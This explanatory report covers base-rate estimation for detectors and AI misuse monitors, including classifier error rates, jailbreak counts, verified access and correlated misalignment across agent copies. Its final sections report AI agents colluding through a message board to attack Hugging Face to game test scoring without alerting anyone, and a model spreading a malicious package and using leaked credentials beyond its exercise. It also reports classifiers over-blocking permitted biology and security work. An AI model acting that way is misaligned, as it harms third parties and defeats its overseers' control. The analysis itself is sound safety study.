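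*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that adjust the averaging period as they run, lengthening it when the base rate is steady and shortening it when the base rate moves. This doesn't require knowing in advance how much the base rate will move. The paper proves that, apart from minor factors, no method can guarantee lower regret. In the main term of the guarantee, regret only doubles when the base rate moves eight times as much over the same length of time. In experiments, the algorithms were often 1% to 3% more accurate than earlier methods.

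Alsulaimawi tested a simpler tracker that updates its prior slightly after each case. When the base rate jumped from 3% to 12%, the prior took about 30 to 50 cases to catch up, which would have included about four to six members of the rare class. If threats were 1 in 1,000, 50 cases would probably include none, so no method could respond that quickly.

The tracker also risks a feedback loop, because it uses its current prior to classify the cases from which it estimates the next one. Alsulaimawi limits how far the prior can move at each step and adds a second signal that doesn't depend on the prior, the share of recent cases that look more like threats than harmless ones. But that share includes false alarms, so for the login program in calm times it would be about 1%, a hundred times the base rate. The experiments changed only the class proportions, so the label-shift assumption was true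 by design. The tracker also did worse than a confusion matrix once calibration errors reached about 20 percentage points.

More recent methods mostly improve the averaging. Hu and Barria combine an online form of the iterative method with a statistical model of which class mixes are plausible. On standard image collections, their estimates were up to 12% closer to the true mix than those of earlier methods, by a standard measure of distance. They also prove that faster adjustment reduces accuracy. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies a similar correction to CLIP, a model that matches images to text, without retraining it. Both methods assume label shift, which is more likely to hold for photographs of animals and vehicles than for attackers who are trying to avoid detection.

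### How quickly can a test detect a surge?

An operator may only need to know whether the base rate has risen at all. The standard tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total that starts at zero. For each new case, it adds 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 if not, then subtracts the usual share flagged and a small tolerance:

new total = max(0, old total + alarm − usual share − tolerance)

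In calm times the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays near zero. In a surge the total climbs, and the test signals a change when the total reaches a fixed level. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximate delay as that level divided by the amount by which the rise in the share flagged exceeds the tolerance. The average wait for a false signal grows exponentially with the level.

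The table applies the test to a rise in intrusions from 1 login in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which raises the share flagged from 1.01% to 1.94%. The tolerance is half that rise, and the figures are approximate.

| Level | Logins before the test detects the surge | Intrusions in that time | Logins between false signals in calm times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 11 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 21 | 490,000 |
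| 15 | 3,200 | 32 | 17 million |

Tripling the level triples the delay but makes false signals more than a thousand times rarer, which is usually worthwhile. Small surges are much harder to detect. If intrusions rose only to 1 in 1,000, a test with a false signal every 490,000 logins would need tens of thousands of logins to detect the rise, because the extra alarms would be few compared with the ordinary variation in false alarms.

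A detector that adapts can hide a surge from the test. Minato and colleagues ran CUSUM on the errors of a classifier that keeps retraining itself. At a medium alarm level, the test missed 8% of sudden changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. After the larger changes, the classifier corrected itself so fast that the errors stopped before the total reached the alarm level. A threat detector that keeps adjusting its own threshold might likewise bring its alarm rate back to normal before anyone noticed a surge. Running the test on the alarms of a second copy with a fixed threshold would avoid this.

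### When threats or harmless cases look different

CUSUM can show that alarms have become more common, but not why. The share of logins flagged would also rise from 1.01% to 1.94% if intrusions stayed at 1 in 10,000 and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.93%, perhaps because staff had started working from home. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, calculated with the old false-positive rate, would then put the base rate at 1%, a hundred times too high.

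A change in the mix of familiar harmless cases can have the same effect. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with three classes, A, B and C. The classifier never mistakes B for A, but it mistakes a quarter of C for A. Class A remains half of all cases, while C grows from a quarter to three-eighths and B shrinks to one-eighth. The false-positive rate for A rises from 12.5% to 18.75%, although neither the classifier nor the appearance of any class has changed. Anyone using the old rate would estimate A's share at 55% instead of 50%.

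Estimating each group separately solves this problem. A confusion matrix with all three classes would give the right answer. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes an algorithm that divides the classes into subgroups and estimates their proportions from unlabelled data. Neither approach can account for a kind of harmless activity that was absent from the training data.

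New kinds of threat cause the opposite error. Suppose intrusions rise to 1 login in 100, but the intruders use a new method that the program detects only 10% of the time. The share flagged rises to 1.09%, and the estimated base rate is about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

Checking the alarms by hand would not reveal the mistake. In a million logins, analysts would investigate 10,900 alarms and confirm 1,000 intrusions, which also suggests a base rate of 0.1%. The two estimates agree because both depend on the same alarms, and neither includes the 9,000 intrusions that the program missed. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that people learn the truth only about the cases the detector selects.

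Selective labels can also make a detector worse over time. If the company retrains the program and labels every unflagged login harmless, the program learns to classify the new method as harmless. If the company sets the prior by counting confirmed intrusions, a low count raises the threshold, which reduces alarms and lowers the count further. User reports are also incomplete. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured prevalence of violations on Pinterest, because many users don't report the violations they see and some were looking for that content.

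### Attackers who respond to the threshold

An attacker who discovers a detector's threshold can stay just below it, whereas a disease doesn't change its symptoms because doctors have changed their cutoff. If the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker can adapt again. Each adjustment then changes what threats look like, but the next estimate of the base rate assumes they look the same as before.

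Attackers can also target the base-rate estimate. In calm times, about 9,300 decoy logins per million, harmless but suspicious, would look like a surge in attacks to 1 in 100 logins. A company that responded by locking accounts on weak evidence would disrupt its own work. An attacker could also send decoys for weeks, until the company regarded a high alarm rate as normal, and then begin the real intrusion.

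Saerens and colleagues mention an alternative that needs no estimate, the *min-max* rule, which sets the threshold for the least favourable base rate. In the login example, a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm $10, so the rule lowers the threshold until the false-positive rate is 100 times the miss rate, which makes the expected cost per login the same at every base rate. If the program's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the rule would miss about 0.16% of intrusions and lock out about 16% of employees. This would cost $1.55 million per million logins, while ignoring every intrusion in calm times would cost only $100,000. The rule is very expensive when threats are usually rare, and it protects against changes in the number of attacks but not against new methods.

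### How large must a random audit be?

In a random audit, auditors thoroughly examine cases chosen by chance, whether or not the detector flagged them. The share of threats among these cases estimates the base rate, and this estimate doesn't depend on the detector's error rates or on how attackers respond to its threshold. An audit can also reveal threats that the detector misses, if the auditors can recognise them.

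The size of the audit depends on how rare threats are. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor needs to examine about 3 / base rate items. To estimate the base rate within a margin of error *h*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 1.96² × base rate / *h*² items, according to a formula that Dobi and colleagues use.

| Base rate | To find at least one threat | To estimate within ±50% | To estimate within ±20% |
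|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 |

An audit of 3,000 cases that finds no threats therefore suggests only that the base rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Auditors can get a better estimate by sampling suspicious cases more often and weighting the results to compensate. If a company audits 1 in 10 flagged logins and 1 in 1,000 unflagged logins, each intrusion it finds counts as 10 if the login was flagged and 1,000 if it was not. At Pinterest, favouring content with high risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. The weights keep the estimate correct on average even if the risk scores are poor. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, much worse scores made the margin of error 63% wider but introduced almost no bias. Relying too heavily on the scores also widened the margin,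 which was almost three times as wide at the most extreme setting as at the moderate one.

The unflagged cases still limit how well the company can estimate the base rate. Suppose it applies this audit to a million logins during the original surge, when the program misses 500 intrusions. It would examine about 980 unflagged logins, with about a 60% chance that none is an intrusion. Finding one would suggest 1,000 misses, and finding none would be compatible with any number up to about 3,000.

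Auditors make mistakes too, and for rare threats their false positives matter as much as the detector's. Pinterest uses language models to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of several policies, at about 5% of the cost of human review. These samples are large enough to detect week-to-week changes of around 5% to 6.5%. Pinterest sends a random subset of each sample to human reviewers to measure the models' error rates, and experts review the violations that most affect the estimate. If the auditor and the detector are similar models, they may make the same mistakes, so human checks are even more important.

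Testers have another option when they can generate cases themselves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. It collects answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. This method makes very rare outputs measurable, but a company can't generate its intruders' logins this way.

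Audits are better at detecting a large surge in intrusions than at measuring the base rate when intrusions are rare. At a base rate of 1 intrusion per 10,000 logins, a company that audits 1,000 random logins a day would find one about every ten days, and would need months to estimate the rate even roughly. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, the company would find about ten intrusions on the first day, even if the program had flagged none of them.

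## How rare is AI misuse, and what do the monitors' error rates imply?

AI companies publish some error rates for the monitors that check their models for misuse, but they rarely publish estimates of how common misuse is. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of the flags are correct, though they can set limits on it. In December 2025, a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of queries to one of Anthropic's Claude models, so it caught misuse in at most 1 query in 2,000. If 1 query in 100,000 was misuse, about 98% of the flags were false alarms.

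A monitor with such low precision can still be worth running if a false alarm does the user little harm. But the false alarms fall mostly on people such as biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary questions resemble misuse. Companies have begun to give verified professionals looser safeguards. This approach works much like IFF and has some of the same weaknesses.

### How a misuse monitor works

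Most misuse monitors are built around *classifiers*, smaller AI models trained to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Anthropic's first system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which a single classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic had testers search for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. They found 13 serious ones in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one.

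Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so the final version has two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra computation, and it averages its score over a stretch of text so that one alarming word is unlikely to set it off. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged fewer than 1 in 100 of those.

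Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers agreed more closely, so pairing them added less. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks only whether an exchange concerns a sensitive subject such as biology.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks of this kind and to identify false positives. A company can respond to a flag by recording it, passing the request to a weaker model, refusing to answer, having a person review the account, or banning the user.

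### What have developers published?

The table gives the main figures for Anthropic's monitors. None comes with an estimate of how common misuse was.

| Monitor | Evidence on detection | Flags on real traffic | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38% | Query |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | Query |
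| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | No serious jailbreak that worked across tasks | Under 5% | Session |
| Fable 5's revised cyber classifier, June 2026 | Blocked one technique over 99% of the time | More than before, no figure | – |
| Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, September 2026 | Flagged essentially every harmful test example | About 60% fewer than Fable 5 | Claude Code session |

Only the first and last rows approximate an overall detection rate. In the automated tests that Anthropic summarises, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4% against a guarded one, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Real attackers may use better or worse methods than those tested. The last row gives the share of harmful examples that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged in Anthropic's own test, and a score near 100% can't show how well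 they would detect harder cases.

The rate of one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts measures how hard a hole is to find, not how often the monitor misses an attack. Anyone who finds a hole can use it repeatedly or share it. The count is also too small to rank this system against the previous two-stage version, which had five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found one or two in 198,000.

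The false-positive figures should also be read carefully. Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.38% a refusal rate on production traffic, while Anthropic elsewhere calls it an increase in refusals of harmless queries. Under the second description, every extra refusal is a mistake. That is probably close to the truth, but it assumes that none of the extra flags were correct, which is part of what needs to be established. The figure also depends on the threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first system with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The single-classifier design, set to flag the same share of WildChat, refused 0.038%.

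Rates per query and per session can't be compared directly. If a monitor flagged 0.05% of queries at random, it would flag about 5% of 100-query sessions. Fable 5's monitors also cover much more than weapons, including cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of Fable 5.1 on harmless security work. The company took cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though more than two other recent Claude models did. This gives a false-positive rate for security work, which can't be applied to all traffic. A separate test on vulnerability finding again had the problem of selective labels: its sample came from traffic that Anthropic's own probes had picked out, so it can't show how much the probes miss.

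### What precision do these figures allow?

The December 2025 trial gives the tightest limits. The next table assumes the monitor detects 95% of misuse, a figure from the tests of the first system. The monitor flags 500 of every million queries.

| Assumed base rate | Real misuse flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 499 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
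| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 405 | 19% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 380 | 120 | 76% |

Here the number of flags is known, whereas in the earlier login example the false-positive rate was known and the number of alarms varied. With the number of flags fixed, each additional real case among them means one fewer false alarm. The base rate can't be much above 1 in 1,900 unless the monitor detects far less than 95% of misuse. If it detects only half, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

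The share of flags that human reviewers confirm in a random sample would give the precision, but that figure is missing. Estimating the base rate would also require a realistic detection rate or an audit of unflagged queries. Companies publish reports on accounts they have banned, which show that misuse happens and what it looks like. But a count of banned accounts leaves out everyone the company failed to catch, and it can't be converted to a share without the number of accounts checked.

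The launch figure for Fable 5 is enough only for an illustration. If 1 in 10,000 sessions involved misuse, and the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions and caught all the misuse, 1 in 400 flagged sessions would involve misuse.

What counts as "real" also depends on whether the standard is the company's policy or the user's intent. A security tester who asks for help breaking into a client's network, with the client's permission, may be making a request that the classifier should flag. That flag is correct under the policy but a false alarm if the standard is intent, like the benign triggers that made up half the alerts at the Illinois computing centre. A monitor can therefore have high precision in detecting what the developer prohibits but very low precision in detecting criminals.

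### Why is precision higher on test sets?

Like SIR-Bench, discussed earlier, test sets for misuse monitors contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through. If 1,000 of 100,000 interactions are attacks, it stops 900 attacks and interrupts 990 harmless interactions, so its precision, the share of stopped interactions that are attacks, is 47.6%. The same defence would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that was half attacks, and 0.9% where 1 interaction in 10,000 was an attack.

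*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, uses Bayes' rule to recalculate precision for a chosen base rate. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which small tests measure imprecisely. If a monitor flags none of 300 harmless cases, the calculation gives a precision of 100% at every base rate. But the true false-positive rate could still be about 1%, and with a 90% detection rate and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision would then be under 1%. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service, allows for this uncertainty by using the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for both error rates. It reports results at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which could be much too high for the rarest kinds of misuse.

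Test sets can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Developers often fill the harmless half with difficult examples, such as a chemistry teacher's question about explosives, but most real traffic doesn't involve such topics. *Evaluating Deception* recommends adjusting the false-positive rate to match deployment traffic and reporting precision for a range of base rates.

A company can set a threshold without estimating the base rate by starting from the number of cases its staff can review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach and sets the threshold using harmless traffic alone. When misuse is rare, nearly all flags come from harmless traffic, so the false-positive rate determines the workload. One earlier protocol let reviewers examine 2% of cases, which would mean 20,000 a day for a service with a million daily sessions.

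According to the benchmark, language models also often score suspicion on a coarse scale, such as 0 to 10, which limits how far a higher threshold can reduce false positives. If a monitor gives the top score to 0.5% of harmless sessions, its false-positive rate can't fall below 0.5% unless the threshold is set so high that the monitor flags nothing.

### When are mostly false flags acceptable?

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on what it does to the user. Under the earlier rule for setting thresholds, a response is worthwhile when the odds of misuse exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. All the costs in the table are invented, including the $100,000 of harm assumed for each missed case of misuse.

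| Response | Cost to an innocent user or the company | Worthwhile if the probability of misuse exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a weaker model | $0.10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Have a person review the account | $20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Ban the account | $10,000 | 1 in 11 |

With a precision of 2%, the first two responses make sense, but an automatic ban does not. A miss would be much more harmful if it involved weapons that could kill thousands of people, so a company might reasonably reroute even requests that are almost certainly innocent.

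Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin". Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. This makes each false alarm less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold. False alarms still do some harm, because users chose Fable 5 for things that the older model can't do.

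### What changed after a stronger model and a new jailbreak?

Developers have documented several changes to their safeguards that followed testers' findings or changes in what models could do, but Anthropic's announcements do not cite a measured rise in misuse.

The release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 was the first such change. Anthropic considered the model much more useful to attackers than its predecessors. That makes each miss more harmful and may attract more attackers, and both are reasons to lower the threshold. The company widened the safety margin for cybersecurity and blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It cites a US intelligence assessment that some states probably maintain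 biological weapons programmes as evidence of the threat. The assessment suggests that dangerous users may exist, but does not measure how many of the model's biology questions come from them.

A reported jailbreak led to the next change. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

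The report came from researchers, so it was weak evidence that attacks had become more common. It was better evidence of a gap in detection. How much that gap mattered is less clear, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the attack code. Those findings suggest that missing such a request did little additional harm, while the new classifier burdened programmers. But a published technique can spread quickly, so a company that waits until it measures a surge in attacks may respond too late.

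Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The first two criteria mainly concern the harm from a miss, and the last two concern how soon the base rate might rise. The scale also considers what other tools can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4j flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would add nothing today because every scanner detects it.

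Anthropic later relaxed its safeguards. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests. If so, most of the improvement came from distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately, rather than from a higher threshold.

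The change in September is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company had decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Part of the drop therefore reflects a new definition of misuse. Elsewhere in the announcement, the 60% refers to all interventions per session. The two descriptions can both be true, but outsiders can't tell from them how much better the classifier became at recognising requests it should still block.

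### Who bears the false positives?

An average flag rate over all traffic doesn't show how unevenly flags are distributed across types of query. If all the flags in the December 2025 trial had come from the 1% of queries closest to weapons science, the monitor would have flagged 5% of those and none of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

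An unsigned test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set to Fable 5. The older Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
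| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject. The rates for biology are informative despite the small samples, and they fit Anthropic's account that it deliberately blocked almost the whole subject. The zero rates are less informative, because no blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 6%, which would be very high on ordinary traffic.

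Larger tests show the same concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted blocked answers as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. More than a third of those questions must therefore have been blocked and then answered correctly by the weaker model.

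Security professionals also complained. *Cybersecurity researchers are dissatisfied with the restrictions in Anthropic's Fable* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report of a TechCrunch story, quotes IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that the model rejected even the harmless task of reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that just asking for secure code could trigger the safeguards, and suspected that they reacted to keywords. None of the computer-security questions in the exam test triggered a block, which suggests a more complicated explanation. But exam questions are very different from practical work on code, and complaints from people who were blocked can't show how often blocking happens.

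Changing a classifier helps some groups much more than others. The technology site Noqta reported that after the August update, total switches to a weaker model fell by 67% on the Claude.ai website but by 17% in Claude Code, a tool for programmers. If biology-related switches fell by 85% in both places and nothing else changed, biology had caused about 79% of switches on the website and 20% in Claude Code before the update. Professional biologists benefited less than students and patients because the safeguards still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

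In cybersecurity, a false positive can also help attackers, because a defender who can't get help finding a flaw may leave it open. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders made a similar argument when the export controls took Fable 5 offline. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include some attacks that the blocked user would have prevented.

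### Verified access as IFF for users

The same request can come from a criminal or from someone a company has invited to test its defences, so even a better classifier can't always tell them apart. Verified-access programmes use evidence about the user instead. A verified user has provided strong evidence of being friendly, like an aircraft that sends the right encrypted reply to an identification signal. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it would block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to "known good actors".

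Anthropic already exempted some users from its weapons classifiers in 2025, after its staff checked whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. The security check matters because a thief with a verified account would appear to be a legitimate user. The company also paid outside firms to watch for leaked credentials.

The programmes have since grown. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and the two more restricted ones cap approved users at 75 and 25, according to an Anthropic help page. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and in April 2026 it added a more permissive model for vetted defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes identity checks meant to admit legitimate users, large and small.

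Being unverified is much weaker evidence of misuse than being verified is of legitimate use, just as a silent transponder proves less than a correct reply. Suppose 1 in 1,000 high-risk security requests is misuse and attackers never get verified. The likelihood ratio for being unverified is then 1 divided by the share of legitimate requests that come from unverified users.

| Legitimate requests from verified users | Likelihood ratio of being unverified | Chance that an unverified request is misuse |
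|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |

When a verification programme is new, being unverified is almost no evidence of misuse. Even if verified users made 99% of legitimate requests, an unverified request would be about ten times as likely to be legitimate as not. People may be unverified because they are students, work alone, have never heard of the programme or can't qualify. In September 2026, for example, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a French hospital's security team had no way to identify itself as friendly.

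Blocking unverified users from the riskiest work may still be right, given the harm a few attackers could do. But it would be a mistake to treat lack of verification as a sign of bad intent, for example by banning people who repeatedly trigger the classifier while doing their jobs. An unverified user who gets a weaker model is harmed far less than the crew of an aircraft with a broken transponder, and can apply for access later.

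The export controls of June 2026 show what can happen when a rule covers only some users and a company can't tell which ones. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

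Verified users still need to be monitored, because verification establishes who they are, not what they are doing. A verified user might turn malicious or lose control of an account, and Anthropic prohibits some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, in every tier. The classifiers also still make mistakes about approved users and may block their permitted work. When OpenAI announced trusted access, it warned that its monitors might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them.

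## Does misalignment have a base rate that a monitor can use?

Misalignment has a usable base rate only for a particular model doing a particular kind of work. An average over many models and tasks can badly mislead a monitor, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Misbehaviour may be almost absent in one version or task and appear in most of the agents running at once in another. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents run by OpenAI found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

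### Why copies of a model are not like users

A chatbot's users have different aims, and most know nothing of each other, so one user's request for help with a weapon is little reason to suspect the next user. The share of a million users who misuse the chatbot should change slowly unless something connects them, such as a published jailbreak.

Agents built on the same model share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. They often also share instructions, tools and faulty tasks. If one copy cheats when its task is impossible, other copies given the same task probably will too.

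A *deployment* here means one version of a model doing one kind of work. Suppose that 1 deployment in 100 is prone to misalignment and 60% of its agents misbehave, while no agents misbehave in the other 99. The average rate of misbehavior across deployments is 0.6%, but no deployment has that rate.

A company now tests 1,200 agents in one deployment and finds no misbehaviour. In this example 99% of deployments would give the same clean result, so the company learns that this deployment is very probably safe but learns almost nothing about the next one. The test would be strong evidence of a lower rate if every agent instead had an independent 0.6% chance of misbehaving, because the chance of a clean result would then be about 1 in 1,400.

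Statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative about the average rate. For *n* agents, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' outcomes, it is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation | 1,200 agents are worth | 1,000,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,000,000 |
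| 0.01 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6, as in the example | 1.7 | 1.7 |

After the first few agents in each deployment, only testing more deployments raises the chance of finding a prone one. Testing five agents in each of 300 deployments (1,500 agents in total) has about a 95% chance of finding at least one prone deployment, while testing 1,200 agents in a single deployment has a 1% chance.

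Correlation also makes a confirmed case much more informative. In the example, after one confirmed case, the probability that the next agent in the same deployment will misbehave rises from 0.6% to 60%.

Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 1,200 agents in a safe deployment, it raises about 12 flags, all false. In a deployment prone to misalignment, it raises about 650, of which 99% are correct. Across all 100 deployments, 35% of flags are correct, but no single deployment has a precision close to that average. The number of flags is much more reliable for judging whether a deployment is prone to misalignment than a single flag is for judging whether an agent is misaligned.

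But false alarms can also be correlated. One authorised security test might set off hundreds of flags, so someone still has to check a few of them before treating a rise in flags as a surge of misalignment.

### How common was misbehaviour in the Hugging Face attack?

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the attack, written by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way.

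Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. By 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The share that took part depends on which agents are counted.

| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were at least 20,000 | 3.5% or less |
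| The roughly 1,200 that used the message board at any time | About 58% |
| The 533 that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |

The first figure is correct only if no agents off the board took part, since METR studied only agents that had used it. The middle figure understates how readily agents joined, because some of the 1,200 had finished before the attack began. None of these figures is the model's general base rate of misalignment. A monitor judging a newly launched agent would have needed a rate closer to the first figure. Once the agent had just found the board, the monitor would have needed the last one.

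The rate also changed quickly. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. A prior based on the earlier rate would then have been far too low.

Shared weights, shared impossible tasks and contact with other agents could each explain the rise, and the transcripts contain signs of all three. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But when METR had a language model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined around the peak, the model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers. These figures suggest that having the same problem mattered more than loyalty to peers, though METR did not have time to check the tags in detail.

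About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The 95% share does not show that the prototype was more likely to join the attack, because the share also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI launched.

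The agents were just as uniform in failing to report what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would try would have been about 2 in a million. Some agents wrote that they had no way to contact anyone, a reason that would have applied to every copy. A company therefore can't assume that at least one of a thousand copies will report a problem.

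When the attack ended early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process shut them down, and activity on the board fell sharply. Someone watching the numbers could have mistaken this drop for an improvement in the agents' behavior.

### When the monitored model misclassifies its surroundings

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Each model therefore had to detect whether a system it could reach belonged to the exercise or to somebody else.

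In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated.

Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from that run in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

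The model's instructions described a simulation, so a strong prior for one was reasonable, but enough evidence should outweigh even a strong prior. If 1 exercise in 1,000 were accidentally connected to the internet, ten independent signs, each twice as likely on a real network as in a simulation, would bring the odds of a real connection to about even. The signs were not fully independent, because a complete replica of the internet would produce all of them. Still, the run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and the model even interpreted the companies that installed its package as scripted actors in the exercise. This resembles the scenario fulfillment that Fogarty suggested in the Vincennes case.

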